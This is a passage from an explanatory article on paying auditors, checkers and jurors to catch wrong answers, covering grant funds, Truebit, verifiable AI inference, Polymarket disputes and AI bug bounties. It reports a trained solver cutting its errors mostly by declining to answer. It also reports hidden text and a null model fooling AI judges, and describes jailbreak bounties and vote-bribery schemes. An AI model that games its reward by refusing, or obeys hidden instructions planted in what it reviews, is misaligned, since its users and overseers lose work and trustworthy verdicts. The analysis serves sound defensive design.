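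All of this assumes the judge is always right. Agarwal and colleagues also analyse a version where the judge makes mistakes and the auditor's pay depends on the verdict. Suppose the judge condemns 20 per cent of honest answers. With a catch reward of 25, the auditor breaks even by challenging honest answers (0.2 × 25 − 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 0). With any higher reward, challenging every answer is profitable. A fund with an unreliable jury therefore can't eliminate cheating just by raising the reward.

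Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium formula is an old result about police inspections. In the laboratory experiments they cite, higher penalties led people to inspect less, as the formula predicts. But the penalties also deterred offenders more than it predicts, so a larger deposit probably does some good in practice.

### Why the balance doesn't hold

Even 60 per cent honesty would be hard to maintain. If honesty drifts up to 65 per cent, each audit loses 0.75 on average, so the auditor does fewer. When the audit rate falls below 20 per cent, cheating becomes profitable and honesty starts to fall. It can drop well below 60 per cent before the auditor increases audits again, and the cycle then repeats without settling at the balance point.

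The person running the system wants honest answers and few audits, but no fixed set of these payments makes that an equilibrium as long as cheating brings some gain. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the payments. AI models adjust their behaviour gradually during training, so well-timed changes can in principle hold them near that outcome, even though they wouldn't stay there by themselves.

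### Training a coder and a tester together

They tried this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). The rewards were training signals rather than money. These signals make a model more likely to repeat whatever earned them.

The solver wrote a Python program to solve a problem, or declined to answer. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Software then ran the program on tests with known answers, so the judging in this game was nearly perfect.

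Agarwal and colleagues gave each outcome a value: 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for an error the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error the auditor missed. Training lasted 80 rounds. After each round, a controller measured the average value on separate problems and picked one of eight reward schemes for the next round, favouring those that had recently done well but still trying the others.

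Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured how often the solver submitted a wrong program, which they call a hallucination. Declining to submit a program did not count as an error. They tested each method on 200 new problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
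| Both trained, one fixed set of graded rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The changing rewards cut wrong programs by 52 per cent compared with the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming-contest questions, the rate of wrong programs was 56.75 per cent, which is 32 per cent lower than the 84 per cent for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

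The trained solver improved mostly by declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt every problem, it failed 85 per cent of those in LiveCodeBench, about the same as the original model, and 58 per cent of those in the first set, only slightly fewer than before training. It hadn't become much better at programming, but it had learned which problems to decline. When forced to answer the problems it would have declined, it failed 86 per cent of them in the first set and 99 per cent in LiveCodeBench.

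This is a useful skill, but if refusals don't count as errors, a solver can lower its error rate simply by declining more often. In another run, Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver alone with a small reward for declining. It declined 97.5 per cent of the time, and its error rate fell to 1 per cent. The solver with changing rewards was far more useful, but on LiveCodeBench it scored lower than the original model on their overall measure of value because it declined too often.

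The run with fixed graded rewards comes closest to showing the verifier's dilemma. By round 46 the auditor was staying silent 99.7 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to too little incentive to keep inspecting once correct programs became common. But about 60 per cent of the programs on new problems were still wrong, so errors were not rare. Another possible explanation is the reward scheme. The auditor lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for staying silent. An auditor that wasn't good at writing tests therefore had reason to stay silent however many bugs there were.

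The experiment shows that rewards can lead an auditor to stop reporting bugs, and that changing those rewards can produce a more cautious solver. The results are weak evidence about systems in which 99 answers in 100 are right, because this model was wrong most of the time. They also don't show whether a much stronger solver would learn to write bugs that its auditor can't find. Each method had only one main training run, so some of the difference between methods could be luck.

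### Planting errors for checkers to find

Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying people for every check, but a checker could take the money without checking anything. They also considered paying only for errors found, but nobody would check without some expectation of finding one. For Truebit, a system that runs large computations for blockchain users, they chose to pay for finding errors and to make sure there were some to find.

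For each task, it works like this:

1. The solver prepares a correct answer and a wrong one, and posts a sealed copy of each.
2. A random draw decides whether this task will contain a deliberate error. About one in 1,000 does. Only the solver can see the result.
3. The solver puts forward the correct answer or the wrong one accordingly.
4. Checkers decide whether to object, without knowing the result of the draw.
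5. The solver reveals the draw. If the error was deliberate, the checkers who objected win a jackpot and the customer receives the correct answer.

If each check costs $10, a lone checker spends an average of $10,000 to find each deliberate error, so the jackpot has to be at least that large. Checkers can earn the jackpot even if nobody cheats, so they still have a reason to check when real errors are rare.

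Large jackpots attract people who want to win them without checking. A solver could post a wrong answer and object to it under another name, so solvers must put down deposits larger than the expected jackpot. A checker could also object under several names to get several shares. To prevent this, Truebit halves the payment per objection each time another objection is added, so if one objection earns J, each of k objections earns J/2^(k−1). With a $10,000 jackpot, two objections earn $5,000 each, three earn $2,500 each, and ten earn about $20 each.

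This rule lets an attacker ruin the jackpot for everyone. The attacker waits for a deliberate error and objects a hundred times, so honest checkers get almost nothing. After this happens a few times, the checkers leave and the attacker can safely post a false answer. As a defence, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers choose tasks at random and ignore what happened earlier. If each task gets five checkers on average, the chance that a particular task gets none is about 0.7 per cent (e⁻⁵).

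This checking is expensive. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated in 2017 that customers would pay an extra 500 to 5,000 per cent of the task's cost. Having five checkers each repeat a $10 computation costs $50, which is the low end of that range.

A grant fund could do it more cheaply, because looking for hidden white text costs much less than writing 200 assessments. The organisers could plant two fake applications containing white text and publish inflated grants for them. If checking all 200 applications costs $2,000, a reward of $1,000 for each fake would cover one checker's costs. The fund would also learn how good its checkers were. Checkers who found 19 of the last 20 fakes would probably catch most real cases of white text too.

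This works only if the fakes look like real errors. Checkers who learn to recognise the organisers' style will find the fakes and ignore everything else. An organiser could also tell a friend where the fakes are. And the fund can plant only errors it knows are errors. It can hide white text in an application, but it can't reliably create a grant that is $8,000 too high when jurors disagree about what the project deserves.

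### Random audits

The fund can also set the amount of checking itself. If it pays to have ten of the 200 answers checked every round, whether or not anyone finds an error, each answer's chance of an audit stays at 5 per cent even after years without cheating.

The random draw that decides what gets checked must come after submitters have committed to their work. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to companies that train AI models for customers. The company first posts a tamper-proof commitment to its training records. A random draw then selects parts of the training for a committee to repeat, so the company can't clean up only the parts that the committee will see. In one test on a language model, this added 14.3 per cent to the computing required. None of the attacks tested got past the check when the committee examined the affected part.

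Random audits catch frequent cheating more reliably than rare cheating. If a committee repeats 20 of 200 parts, it has about an 89 per cent chance of catching a company that cheated on 20 parts, but only a 10 per cent chance of catching one that cheated on a single part. Rare cheating matters more for the grant fund, because a submitter may need to falsify only one answer to earn a bribe.

Someone also has to make sure the committee does its work. Su and colleagues assume that most members are honest. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a way to keep an auditor working. The judge sees every answer the auditor flags, plus a random sample of the others. If the judge finds an error in the sample, the auditor pays a penalty. This is an improvement, but the incentive weakens as errors become rare. If one answer in 50 is wrong and the judge samples one unflagged answer in 20, an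 auditor who never checks anything gets caught about once in 1,000 answers. Planting errors in the sample would expose that auditor much sooner.

### Cheap audits and paid checkers

Much of the cost of a formal challenge comes from the deposits, the large committee and the need to be certain before imposing a penalty. *EigenAI* (2026) therefore includes light audits, in which a few randomly chosen computers repeat a model's work but can't penalize anyone. These audits cost little, so customers can run them all the time. If the results differ, anyone can start a full challenge.

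The EigenAI designers calculate the expected profit from cheating as

(1 − π)G − πS

where π is the chance of a challenge, G is the most a cheat can gain and S is the deposit at risk. If a company could gain $10,000 and lose $90,000, cheating would stop paying when π exceeded 10 per cent. Light audits raise π because they may reveal a reason for a challenge. But the formula doesn't explain why anyone would keep running them when they never find anything. The designers suggest small bounties from customers' fees, without setting an amount.

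If light audits are paid, checkers can once again take the money without looking. For a full challenge, EigenAI requires special hardware that can prove which program it ran, and the same proof would work for light audits. But a person has no such way to prove that they read an application carefully.

The simplest remedy is to put checkers on a salary. Suppose the fund pays a firm to read all 200 applications every round, and the firm expects the contract to bring it $5,000 in future profit. If skipping a round's work saves the firm $2,000, the fund needs to catch at least 40 per cent of skipped rounds, and end the contract when it does, to stop skipping from being profitable. Planting one error every other round would be enough. This is Becker and Stigler's wage with monitoring. However, the fund now depends on one firm, and an applicant could bribe that firm with $20,000, which is more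 than the contract is worth to it. Subsidising a prediction market avoids relying on one firm, but as the earlier examples showed, it can take a lot of money to make small errors worth correcting.

### When cheating pays over thousands of queries

Even reliable audits may fail to deter a company that answers queries every day. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies systems in which companies put down a deposit, promise to run a certain AI model and lose part of the deposit if an audit catches them using a cheaper one. When the same deposit covers thousands of queries, it isn't enough for the expected penalty for cheating once to be at least as large as the saving, which is the condition designers usually check.

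Suppose a company has a $10,000 deposit. Each day there is a 10 per cent chance of an audit, and a company caught cheating loses 20 per cent of its remaining deposit. The expected penalty for cheating on the first day is $200 (0.10 × 0.20 × $10,000). If using the cheaper model saves $200 a day, cheating that day brings no profit on average.

After the company is caught once, its deposit is $8,000 and the expected penalty falls to $160. After the fifth time, the deposit is about $3,277 and the expected penalty is $66. The company still saves $200 a day. However often it is caught, it can't lose more than $10,000 in total, and it saves that much in 50 days.

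The size of the problem depends on how long the company expects to stay. If cα is the chance of an audit multiplied by the share of the deposit lost, and δ is roughly the chance that the company will still be taking part the next day, the usual deposit must be multiplied by at least

1 + δcα / (1 − δ)

In the example, cα is 0.02. If δ is 0.95, the deposit has to rise from $10,000 to $13,800. With the original deposit, constant cheating earns an expected profit of about $1,100, allowing for the chance that the company leaves, while cheating on one day in ten earns only about $15. If δ is 0.99, the deposit has to be $29,800.

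Shang and colleagues use values of δ from 0.92 to 0.98. But the exit rates they report, 0.5 to 1.5 per cent a day, imply values of about 0.985 to 0.995, so the problem may be worse than they suggest. For EigenAI and two similar systems, they calculate from the price difference between models that cheating would raise a company's profits by 1.5 to 8 per cent. They don't report catching any company cheating.

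Expelling companies whose deposits fall too low doesn't solve the problem. If the minimum deposit in the example is $5,000, a company is expelled the fourth time it gets caught. That takes 40 days on average, in which the company saves $8,000 by not checking and loses $5,904 of its deposit. It also loses its future fees, but that won't deter a company that was planning to leave anyway.

Taking the whole deposit after the first offence solves the problem, but one mistaken audit would then ruin an honest company. A gentler rule would make companies refill their deposits after every penalty, which would keep the expected penalty in the example at $200 a day.

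Shang and colleagues instead propose more frequent audits for companies that behave suspiciously, larger penalties for those with bad records, and a waiting period before anyone can withdraw a deposit. In simulations with deliberately weak starting penalties, these measures cut the profit from the most damaging kinds of cheating by 31 to 54 per cent. With a starting penalty of 30 per cent of the deposit, no steady rate of cheating was profitable. But a company with a bad record can come back under a new name, so the system has to treat every newcomer with some suspicion. Honest new companies therefore face larger penalties if an audit goes wrong.

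## The people who decide whether an answer was wrong

Running a model again can show that a company used a cheaper one than it promised, but only the jurors can decide that application 17 deserved nothing. If the application persuades them too, every payment goes to the wrong person. The submitter whose model ignored the white text gets a penalty, the speculator who bet against the grant loses the bet, and the challenger loses the deposit. After a few rounds like that, people who want to earn money will study the jurors instead of the applications.

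AI models already take this shortcut. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. When the models saw examples of earlier choices, their explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The harm from bad verdicts depends on what is wrong with them. If jurors are inconsistent, everyone's pay depends partly on chance. If most jurors share a bias, participants can learn to predict it, and if a juror takes bribes, participants can buy that juror's verdict.

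### What deep funding's jurors did

The app in deep funding's trial showed each juror two randomly chosen code repositories and asked which was more valuable to Ethereum, and by what multiple. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months, while the organisers put the total at 700. Jurors disagreed 40 per cent of the time about which project should rank higher.

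Suppose every pair has a right answer and each juror finds it with probability q. Two jurors then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which equals 40 per cent when q is about 0.72. The majority verdict of three such jurors would be right 81 per cent of the time, of five 87 per cent, and of nine 93 per cent. The fund could get more reliable verdicts by asking more people about each pair, at several times the cost. But Niemerg, who built the later app, thinks some of the disagreement reflected real differences about what Ethereum should value. If so, adding jurors would only show which view is more common among the people the fund invited.

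The jurors' ratios were also much larger than those in the consensus they produced. The median juror said one project was worth 5 times as much as the other. When Niemerg fitted a single set of weights to all the comparisons, the median ratio was only 1.8. If two projects share $12,000, a ratio of 5 gives them $10,000 and $2,000, while 1.8 gives them about $7,700 and $4,300.

Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences roughly threefold. But disagreement among jurors could explain much of this apparent exaggeration. If 72 per cent of jurors say that A is worth 5 times as much as B, and the other 28 per cent say the reverse, averaging the logarithms gives a fitted ratio of only about 2, even if nobody exaggerated. Telling jurors to use smaller numbers might then make the estimate worse. If they all said 3 instead of 5, the fitted ratio would fall to about 1.6.

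One juror rated Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After Niemerg reconciled this rating with the other data, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding. The juror may not have intended that, and the app gave no way to find out.

Yeung and colleagues reduce the effect of such ratings in their market by using the Huber loss, a formula that caps the influence of any comparison far enough from the rest. The organisers also considered asking jurors only which project mattered more, but kept the ratios because they feared that jurors would otherwise spread the money too evenly. That would reward anyone who split one project into several repositories.

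### Volunteers and the committee that screens them

Niemerg's new app, Verdict, opened to the public in December 2025. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation reposted the announcement. After about three months, the app had about 50 logins, and roughly 20 jurors had completed the whole process.

A full session consists of ten comparisons and three originality judgments. The organisers estimate 2 to 20 minutes per question, so a session could take from 26 minutes to more than four hours. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* acknowledges that evaluators receive only social recognition for this. Most of the data came from people the programme's lead, Devansh Mehta, had contacted personally. Almost all the judgments on dependencies came from sessions in which he sat with or called a project's maintainers.

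Niemerg wants each of the 98 projects to have at least one person complete the evaluation before receiving any money. That would produce 980 comparisons, more than the whole trial did, from people who know the software well.

The maintainers who decide whether an answer was wrong would also be competing for the money. A maintainer could mark down close rivals, and one who only wanted to qualify could accept every suggestion on the screen. Niemerg welcomes maintainers' judgments of their own projects because they know those projects so well. But a project's originality score determines how much of its grant it keeps, so the fund shouldn't let the project's own maintainer set that score.

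Alternatively, the fund could pay its jurors. A hundred jurors working two hours each at $100 an hour would cost $20,000, or about 6 per cent of the $350,000 in the round. The organisers budgeted $25,000 for the contest that recruits model builders, so this isn't an unusual sum. But hourly pay rewards a juror who clicks through the questions as much as one who reads the code.

The organisers guard against careless answers by having the committee of three screen the jurors' written reasons. Two members can vote to add another. The organisers call this arrangement a stopgap and acknowledge that the committee holds significant power. Two members come from the Dev Tools Guild, which had projects in the round. The third, Mehta, helped run the round, and its operators had added deep funding's own repository to the list of projects.

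Nothing suggests that the committee has favoured anyone, but a small choice can change a payout by thousands of dollars. Suppose three people score a project's originality at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the project is due $35,000 before its dependencies get their share. If the committee rejects the lowest score because its explanation is thin, the average rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and the project keeps another $3,500. The committee could avoid suspicion of favouritism by assessing the explanations without seeing the scores and publishing the judgments it rejects.

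### Jurors who see a model's answer first

Few people know 98 software projects well, so Verdict gives jurors an AI-written summary of each one. Jurors praised this feature more than any other, and some made comparisons they might otherwise have skipped.

The summaries look factual, but jurors who read them also absorb some of the ranking by David Gasquez, the successful contestant. When Niemerg asked a model simply to describe each project, it produced vague promotional text. He therefore told it where each project ranked in Gasquez's weights and gave it examples of how to describe projects at different ranks.

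Verdict also recommends an answer. Niemerg first tried to have a model imitate the ten most active jurors, but it tended to pick whichever project came first and to output "5 times" regardless of the evidence. So he calculated a choice and a ratio from Gasquez's weights, gave them to the model as an anchor, and instructed it to depart from them less than 10 per cent of the time. This made the recommendations more consistent with each other. If the model follows this instruction, it also means that jurors see Gasquez's ranking again, with an explanation attached, at least nine times in ten.

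People give weight to a starting number even when they know it is meaningless. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Even a moderate effect of this kind could prevent a contest from distinguishing good models from bad ones. Suppose two projects deserve the same amount, but the recommender gives one four times as much as the other. A juror who knows the projects but moves partway towards the recommendation might say "twice as much". A submitter who gave the correct answer and one who copied the recommender are then both off by a factor of two, so they get the same penalty.

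Niemerg asked other contestants to contribute recommenders too, though none had done so when he wrote. Jurors would be less likely to follow a single model if they saw several different recommendations, but contestants would also be able to influence the people who judge their work.

Jurors can still catch some errors. Maintainers typically changed a few of the AI-suggested weights in Verdict's table of dependencies. One argued that a dependency should get much more weight because of its role in upcoming Ethereum work, which the AI didn't know about. Checking a list this way takes far less effort than building one.

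The number of corrections doesn't show how many errors the maintainers missed. Some errors would be hard to spot because an AI agent had already cut the list from 13,099 project-and-dependency pairs to 5,314. A maintainer can easily change a weight that looks too low but may not notice that a useful library is missing.

The same AI weights also set the market's opening prices, so a wrong weight puts the same mistake in both the price and the maintainer's table. A trader who corrects the price will lose money if the maintainer doesn't correct the table.

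The organisers could measure the problem by giving half the jurors no recommendations, or by planting known errors in some of the tables. If maintainers corrected only six of ten planted errors, the fund would know roughly how much to trust the rest of their work. But with about 20 complete sessions, there were too few jurors for a precise answer.

### Replacing the jurors with a model

An AI judge would answer thousands of questions without the organisers having to call anyone. *TASTE* is a useful test of the idea because its questions are more like grant decisions than exam questions.

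Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers scored them, with four assigned to each group of three proposals. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference agreed with those of researchers outside the pair 53 per cent of the time, close to chance.

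Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49 per cent. Agreement was higher, at 68 per cent, only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence after talking. These made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those choices 77 per cent of the time. A grant fund could copy the discussions and confidence ratings, but it couldn't discard the hard cases, because those projects still need a grant.

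On the 92 clear pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. None of the others did clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Two of the models that scored near chance, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

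Some of the models' errors would be easy to exploit. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to. An applicant could exploit this by repeating the wording of the fund's announcement.

AI judges can also be too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on 327 research proposals with those of experts. Under standard instructions, the models approved about 65 per cent of the proposals experts considered unsound. Under harsher instructions, they rejected about 85 per cent of the unsound proposals, but a combined measure of accuracy rose only from 48.7 to 56.6 per cent, which suggests that they also rejected many sound ones. Whoever writes the judge's instructions can therefore strongly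 influence its verdicts.

Any AI judge that reads the applications is also open to the attack described at the start of the story. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as a request for positive reviews only, in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. Text that doesn't look like a request can also fool an AI judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. They designed the reply to confuse the AI judge about the layout of the text it was marking, and the "model" achieved a win rate of 86.5 per cent on a popular test.

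Removing invisible text before the judge reads an application would stop the crudest attacks. Keeping the exact judge secret until applications close would also help, because nobody could test their text on it beforehand. But if the fund's AI judge and the submitters' models share a weakness, the same text can mislead them all, and the misled models will get full marks for agreeing with the judge.

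### Paying jurors for agreement

A fund that pays human jurors needs a way to reward care when it doesn't know the right answers. One method is to pay each juror for matching the majority. The argument for this comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Jurors who can't talk to each other also need an obvious answer to converge on, and the truth is often the most obvious one.

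Paying jurors to vote with the majority works well for questions such as who won a football match, but less well when only a careful reader would notice the problem. Suppose a juror finds the white text in application 17 but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that most of the others will miss it. If jurors gain $10 for voting with the majority and lose $10 otherwise, voting to uphold the grant has an expected profit of $4 and voting to strike it out has an expected loss of $4. The payment therefore discourages the juror from reporting the kind of error the fund most needs to hear about.

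When a question has no agreed answer, jurors might find it easiest to coordinate by following the recommendation they all see on their screens. They would then agree almost perfectly and be paid in full, whether or not the recommendation was good.

Jurors can also copy other people's judgments instead of doing the work. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for providing AI services, relies on validators to score the providers and pays validators more when their scores match the consensus. Because the scores were public, a validator could copy them and earn as much as validators who had tested the providers. A copier could even earn more, because random errors in an honest test move its scores away from the consensus.

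Bittensor responded by having validators submit their scores in sealed form and reveal them after a delay, so copiers have only old scores to work from. This makes copying unprofitable when the providers' quality changes quickly. But if an honest validator typically misses the consensus by 5 points, and the consensus moves only 1 point during the delay, copying the old scores is still the better strategy. The relative value of established software projects probably changes slowly too, so sealed scores would give a fund little protection if it kept judging the same projects and publishing the results.

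### Bribes that cost nothing if they work

Paying people for agreement allows an unusually cheap kind of bribe. Buterin described it in a January 2015 post on the "P + epsilon attack" and credited the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller.

Suppose 101 jurors vote on application 17, and each earns $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The applicant publicly promises $11 to every juror who votes to uphold the grant, but only if the majority strikes it out. A juror's earnings are now:

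| Juror's vote | If the majority upholds the grant | If the majority strikes it out |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold | $10 | $11 |
| Strike out | $0 | $10 |

Voting to uphold pays better in both columns. If all the jurors follow their financial interest, they uphold the grant, the condition for the bribe isn't met, and the applicant pays nothing. The applicant needs to show that the money exists, because jurors have to believe the promise. At most 50 jurors can be in a losing minority, so $550 in a smart contract would be enough.

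Requiring deposits from jurors raises that sum but doesn't make a successful bribe more expensive. If jurors in the minority also lose a $50 deposit, the applicant has to promise each juror more than $60. At $61 each, the applicant needs to put $3,050 in the contract, but gets it all back if the plan works.

Real jurors may care about honesty, or about the reputation of the system that pays them. They may also doubt that the other jurors will take the offer seriously. The bribe works only if the applicant can check how each juror voted. A secret ballot would therefore be a strong defence, provided that jurors can't prove their votes even when they want to.

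### How token holders settle Polymarket's disputes

UMA, the service that settles disputed markets on Polymarket, pays for agreement among voters on a large scale. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), its token holders submit sealed votes, reveal them later, and lose some of their tokens if they voted for the losing answer. Their influence depends on how many tokens they hold. On Polymarket, the first dispute normally leads to a new proposal, and only a second dispute sends the question to token holders.

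These few votes have settled some large bets. In March 2025 about $7 million depended on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed mineral deal before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had announced no agreement. The market resolved to "yes".

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the result to one large holder who cast many votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had gone against its users' expectations but didn't refund them. Someone who bought $100,000 of "yes" tokens at 9 cents would have collected about $1.1 million.

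Other disputes arose because the question was unclear. By December 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its own US platform that year. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as going live. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that this question also went to a token vote.

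In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace between the US and Iran was stuck in a dispute. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine token holders controlled half the voting power. The same month, UMA's voters ruled on whether the company Strategy had sold any Bitcoin before 31 May. Traders argued that it had, but Zippfeed reports that the voters upheld "no" because of when the company disclosed the sale.

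No voting system can fix a question whose wording leaves the answer open. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Both finalists were declared winners, but the market's rules allowed only one winner.

Wording doesn't explain the mineral market, though, and concentrated voting power remains a concern even when nobody abuses it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that a few holders can decide the outcome when voting power is concentrated or few people take part. Bloomberg's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes a growing user backlash against decisions that anonymous traders debate in an online chatroom. Some voters may also have bets on the result. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, has said that one set of votes with potential conflicts didn't change the outcome.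 *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that the whole process is open to manipulation.

Restricting who may propose answers, as UMA has allowed since August 2025, doesn't change who votes or how many votes each person has.

### What it should cost to buy a verdict

UMA's defence against corruption is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain from it. The purchase price overstates that cost, because the attacker can sell the tokens afterwards. If the tokens cost K and lose a fraction f of their value before the attacker sells them, the attack costs fK. To deter an attacker who is sure to succeed, the system needs

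fK > V

where V is the gain from the false verdict. Suppose control costs $60 million and the scandal cuts the token's price by 30 per cent. The attack then costs $18 million. An attacker could earn more than that by buying $1.8 million of "yes" tokens at 9 cents and forcing a "yes", if other traders were willing to sell that many at that price.

V also has to include everything the attacker can win with the same tokens. If they can swing five disputes before selling, V includes the gains from all five. Low turnout reduces K, because only votes cast count. If a simple majority decides and holders of half the tokens don't vote, an attacker needs about a quarter of the total supply. Someone who already holds a large share has to buy even less.

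A grant fund with a small jury is also open to bribery, though the sums are smaller. Suppose an applicant would gain $20,000 from a false verdict by a jury of five. Three votes are enough, so the applicant profits if three jurors each accept less than about $6,667. Unpaid volunteers have no wages or deposit to lose, although those whose names are public have reputations to protect.

Hiding the jurors' names makes them harder to bribe. If the fund draws five people from a pool of 500 and the applicant can't find out who they are, the applicant has to bribe 250 people in advance for an even chance of having bribed a majority of the jury. At $200 each, that costs $50,000 for an expected gain of $10,000.

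But the applicant could instead offer $200 to any juror who later proves that they voted the way the applicant wanted. The applicant would then pay only the three jurors the fund draws, so the cost falls back to $600. So the fund needs to keep the votes secret as well as the names. That is hard to combine with deep funding's plan to publish the evaluations after the round, because a juror could agree to put a particular phrase in the written explanation to prove how they voted. The fund could reduce the risk by publishing a summary of the reasons in someone else's words.

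Appeals make bribery more expensive without requiring a large jury for every case. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, roughly doubles the number of jurors at each appeal, so a case might go from 3 jurors to 7 and then 15. If each juror is right 72 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation, the majority is right 81 per cent of the time with 3 jurors, 90 per cent with 7 and 97 per cent with 15. A briber who buys two votes on the first jury gains nothing if an honest challenger appeals, and needs eight votes to win a majority on the third jury.

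Somebody still has to pay for the appeal. If the 15 jurors cost $200 each, the honest side needs $3,000, and a rival applicant who lost only $100 to the inflated grant won't pay that. The fund could reimburse successful appellants or let strangers finance an appeal in return for a share of the loser's deposit. Paying the first jurors according to the final verdict also helps, because a juror who expects a careful appeal then has a reason to report the white text even if the other two missed it.

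## Bounties that AI developers pay for reported faults

In a bounty program, a company that sells an AI model publishes a list of faults it will pay for, and anyone who finds one can report it and claim a bounty. Unlike in a bet or a paid challenge, the company sets the scope and the price, and it decides whether a report qualifies rather than leaving that to a jury.

A bounty hunter who finds the white text in application 17 therefore earns nothing unless the grant fund agrees that it matters. But a hunter can report a kind of fault that nobody had thought to ask about, whereas bettors need someone to open a market first and challengers need a published answer to dispute.

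### One report, from discovery to payment

Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 2026 set out how researchers should test for faults. Suppose a researcher suspects that one customer can see the names of another customer's files. She opens two accounts of her own, because the rules forbid attacking anyone else's, and registers them with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that handles the reports. She also labels her requests with her HackerOne name so that Anthropic can trace her tests. Once she has shown that the fault is real, she must stop testing, and she may not keep any data she comes across.

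A researcher who reports a fault to Anthropic must include steps that Anthropic can repeat and a working demonstration. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days and then tries to reproduce the fault. If it can, and nobody reported the fault earlier, the researcher can expect a bounty. She may publish her findings only after Anthropic confirms in writing that she can.

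The price depends on the details of each report as well as the type of fault. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's engineers assess each report for quality, severity and impact. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards. Its reviewers deduct money if, for example, an attack would work only under unusual conditions, and they can also add a bonus. Most reports don't lead to a confirmed fault, but a single good one can expose several faults in different products.

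### What the developers pay for

Anthropic's main bounty programme covers its infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Jailbreaks have a separate programme with different rules. OpenAI also splits its bounties, as the table shows.

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest posted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Jailbreaks that work across many questions about biological threats | $35,000 |
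| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injection by third parties, data theft, harmful actions by AI agents | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology | Jailbreaks that defeat a fixed set of biological safety questions | $50,000 |
| Google and Alphabet, main programme | Security faults in services with global impact | $101,010 (from July 2024) |

In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants get free access to the protected model and a private list of harmful questions. Anthropic scores the answers they extract against an internal rubric and pays more for detailed and accurate ones. The top reward has risen from $15,000 in an earlier round to $25,000 in 2025 and then to $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full $25,000 only to the first person to clear all five questions with one prompt. OpenAI has since doubled the reward and made the programme permanent, though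 still by invitation. These increases may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that the companies now worry more about them.

OpenAI opened its safety programme to the public on 25 March 2026, according to Pinkston (2026). It covers agents and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services, so an attack like Miyamura's calendar invitation would now seem to qualify. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI pays the $7,500 maximum for severe faults that researchers can reproduce consistently, and that researchers must also recommend a remedy. OpenAI won't pay for a jailbreak that only makes the model rude or gets it to repeat what a search engine would find.

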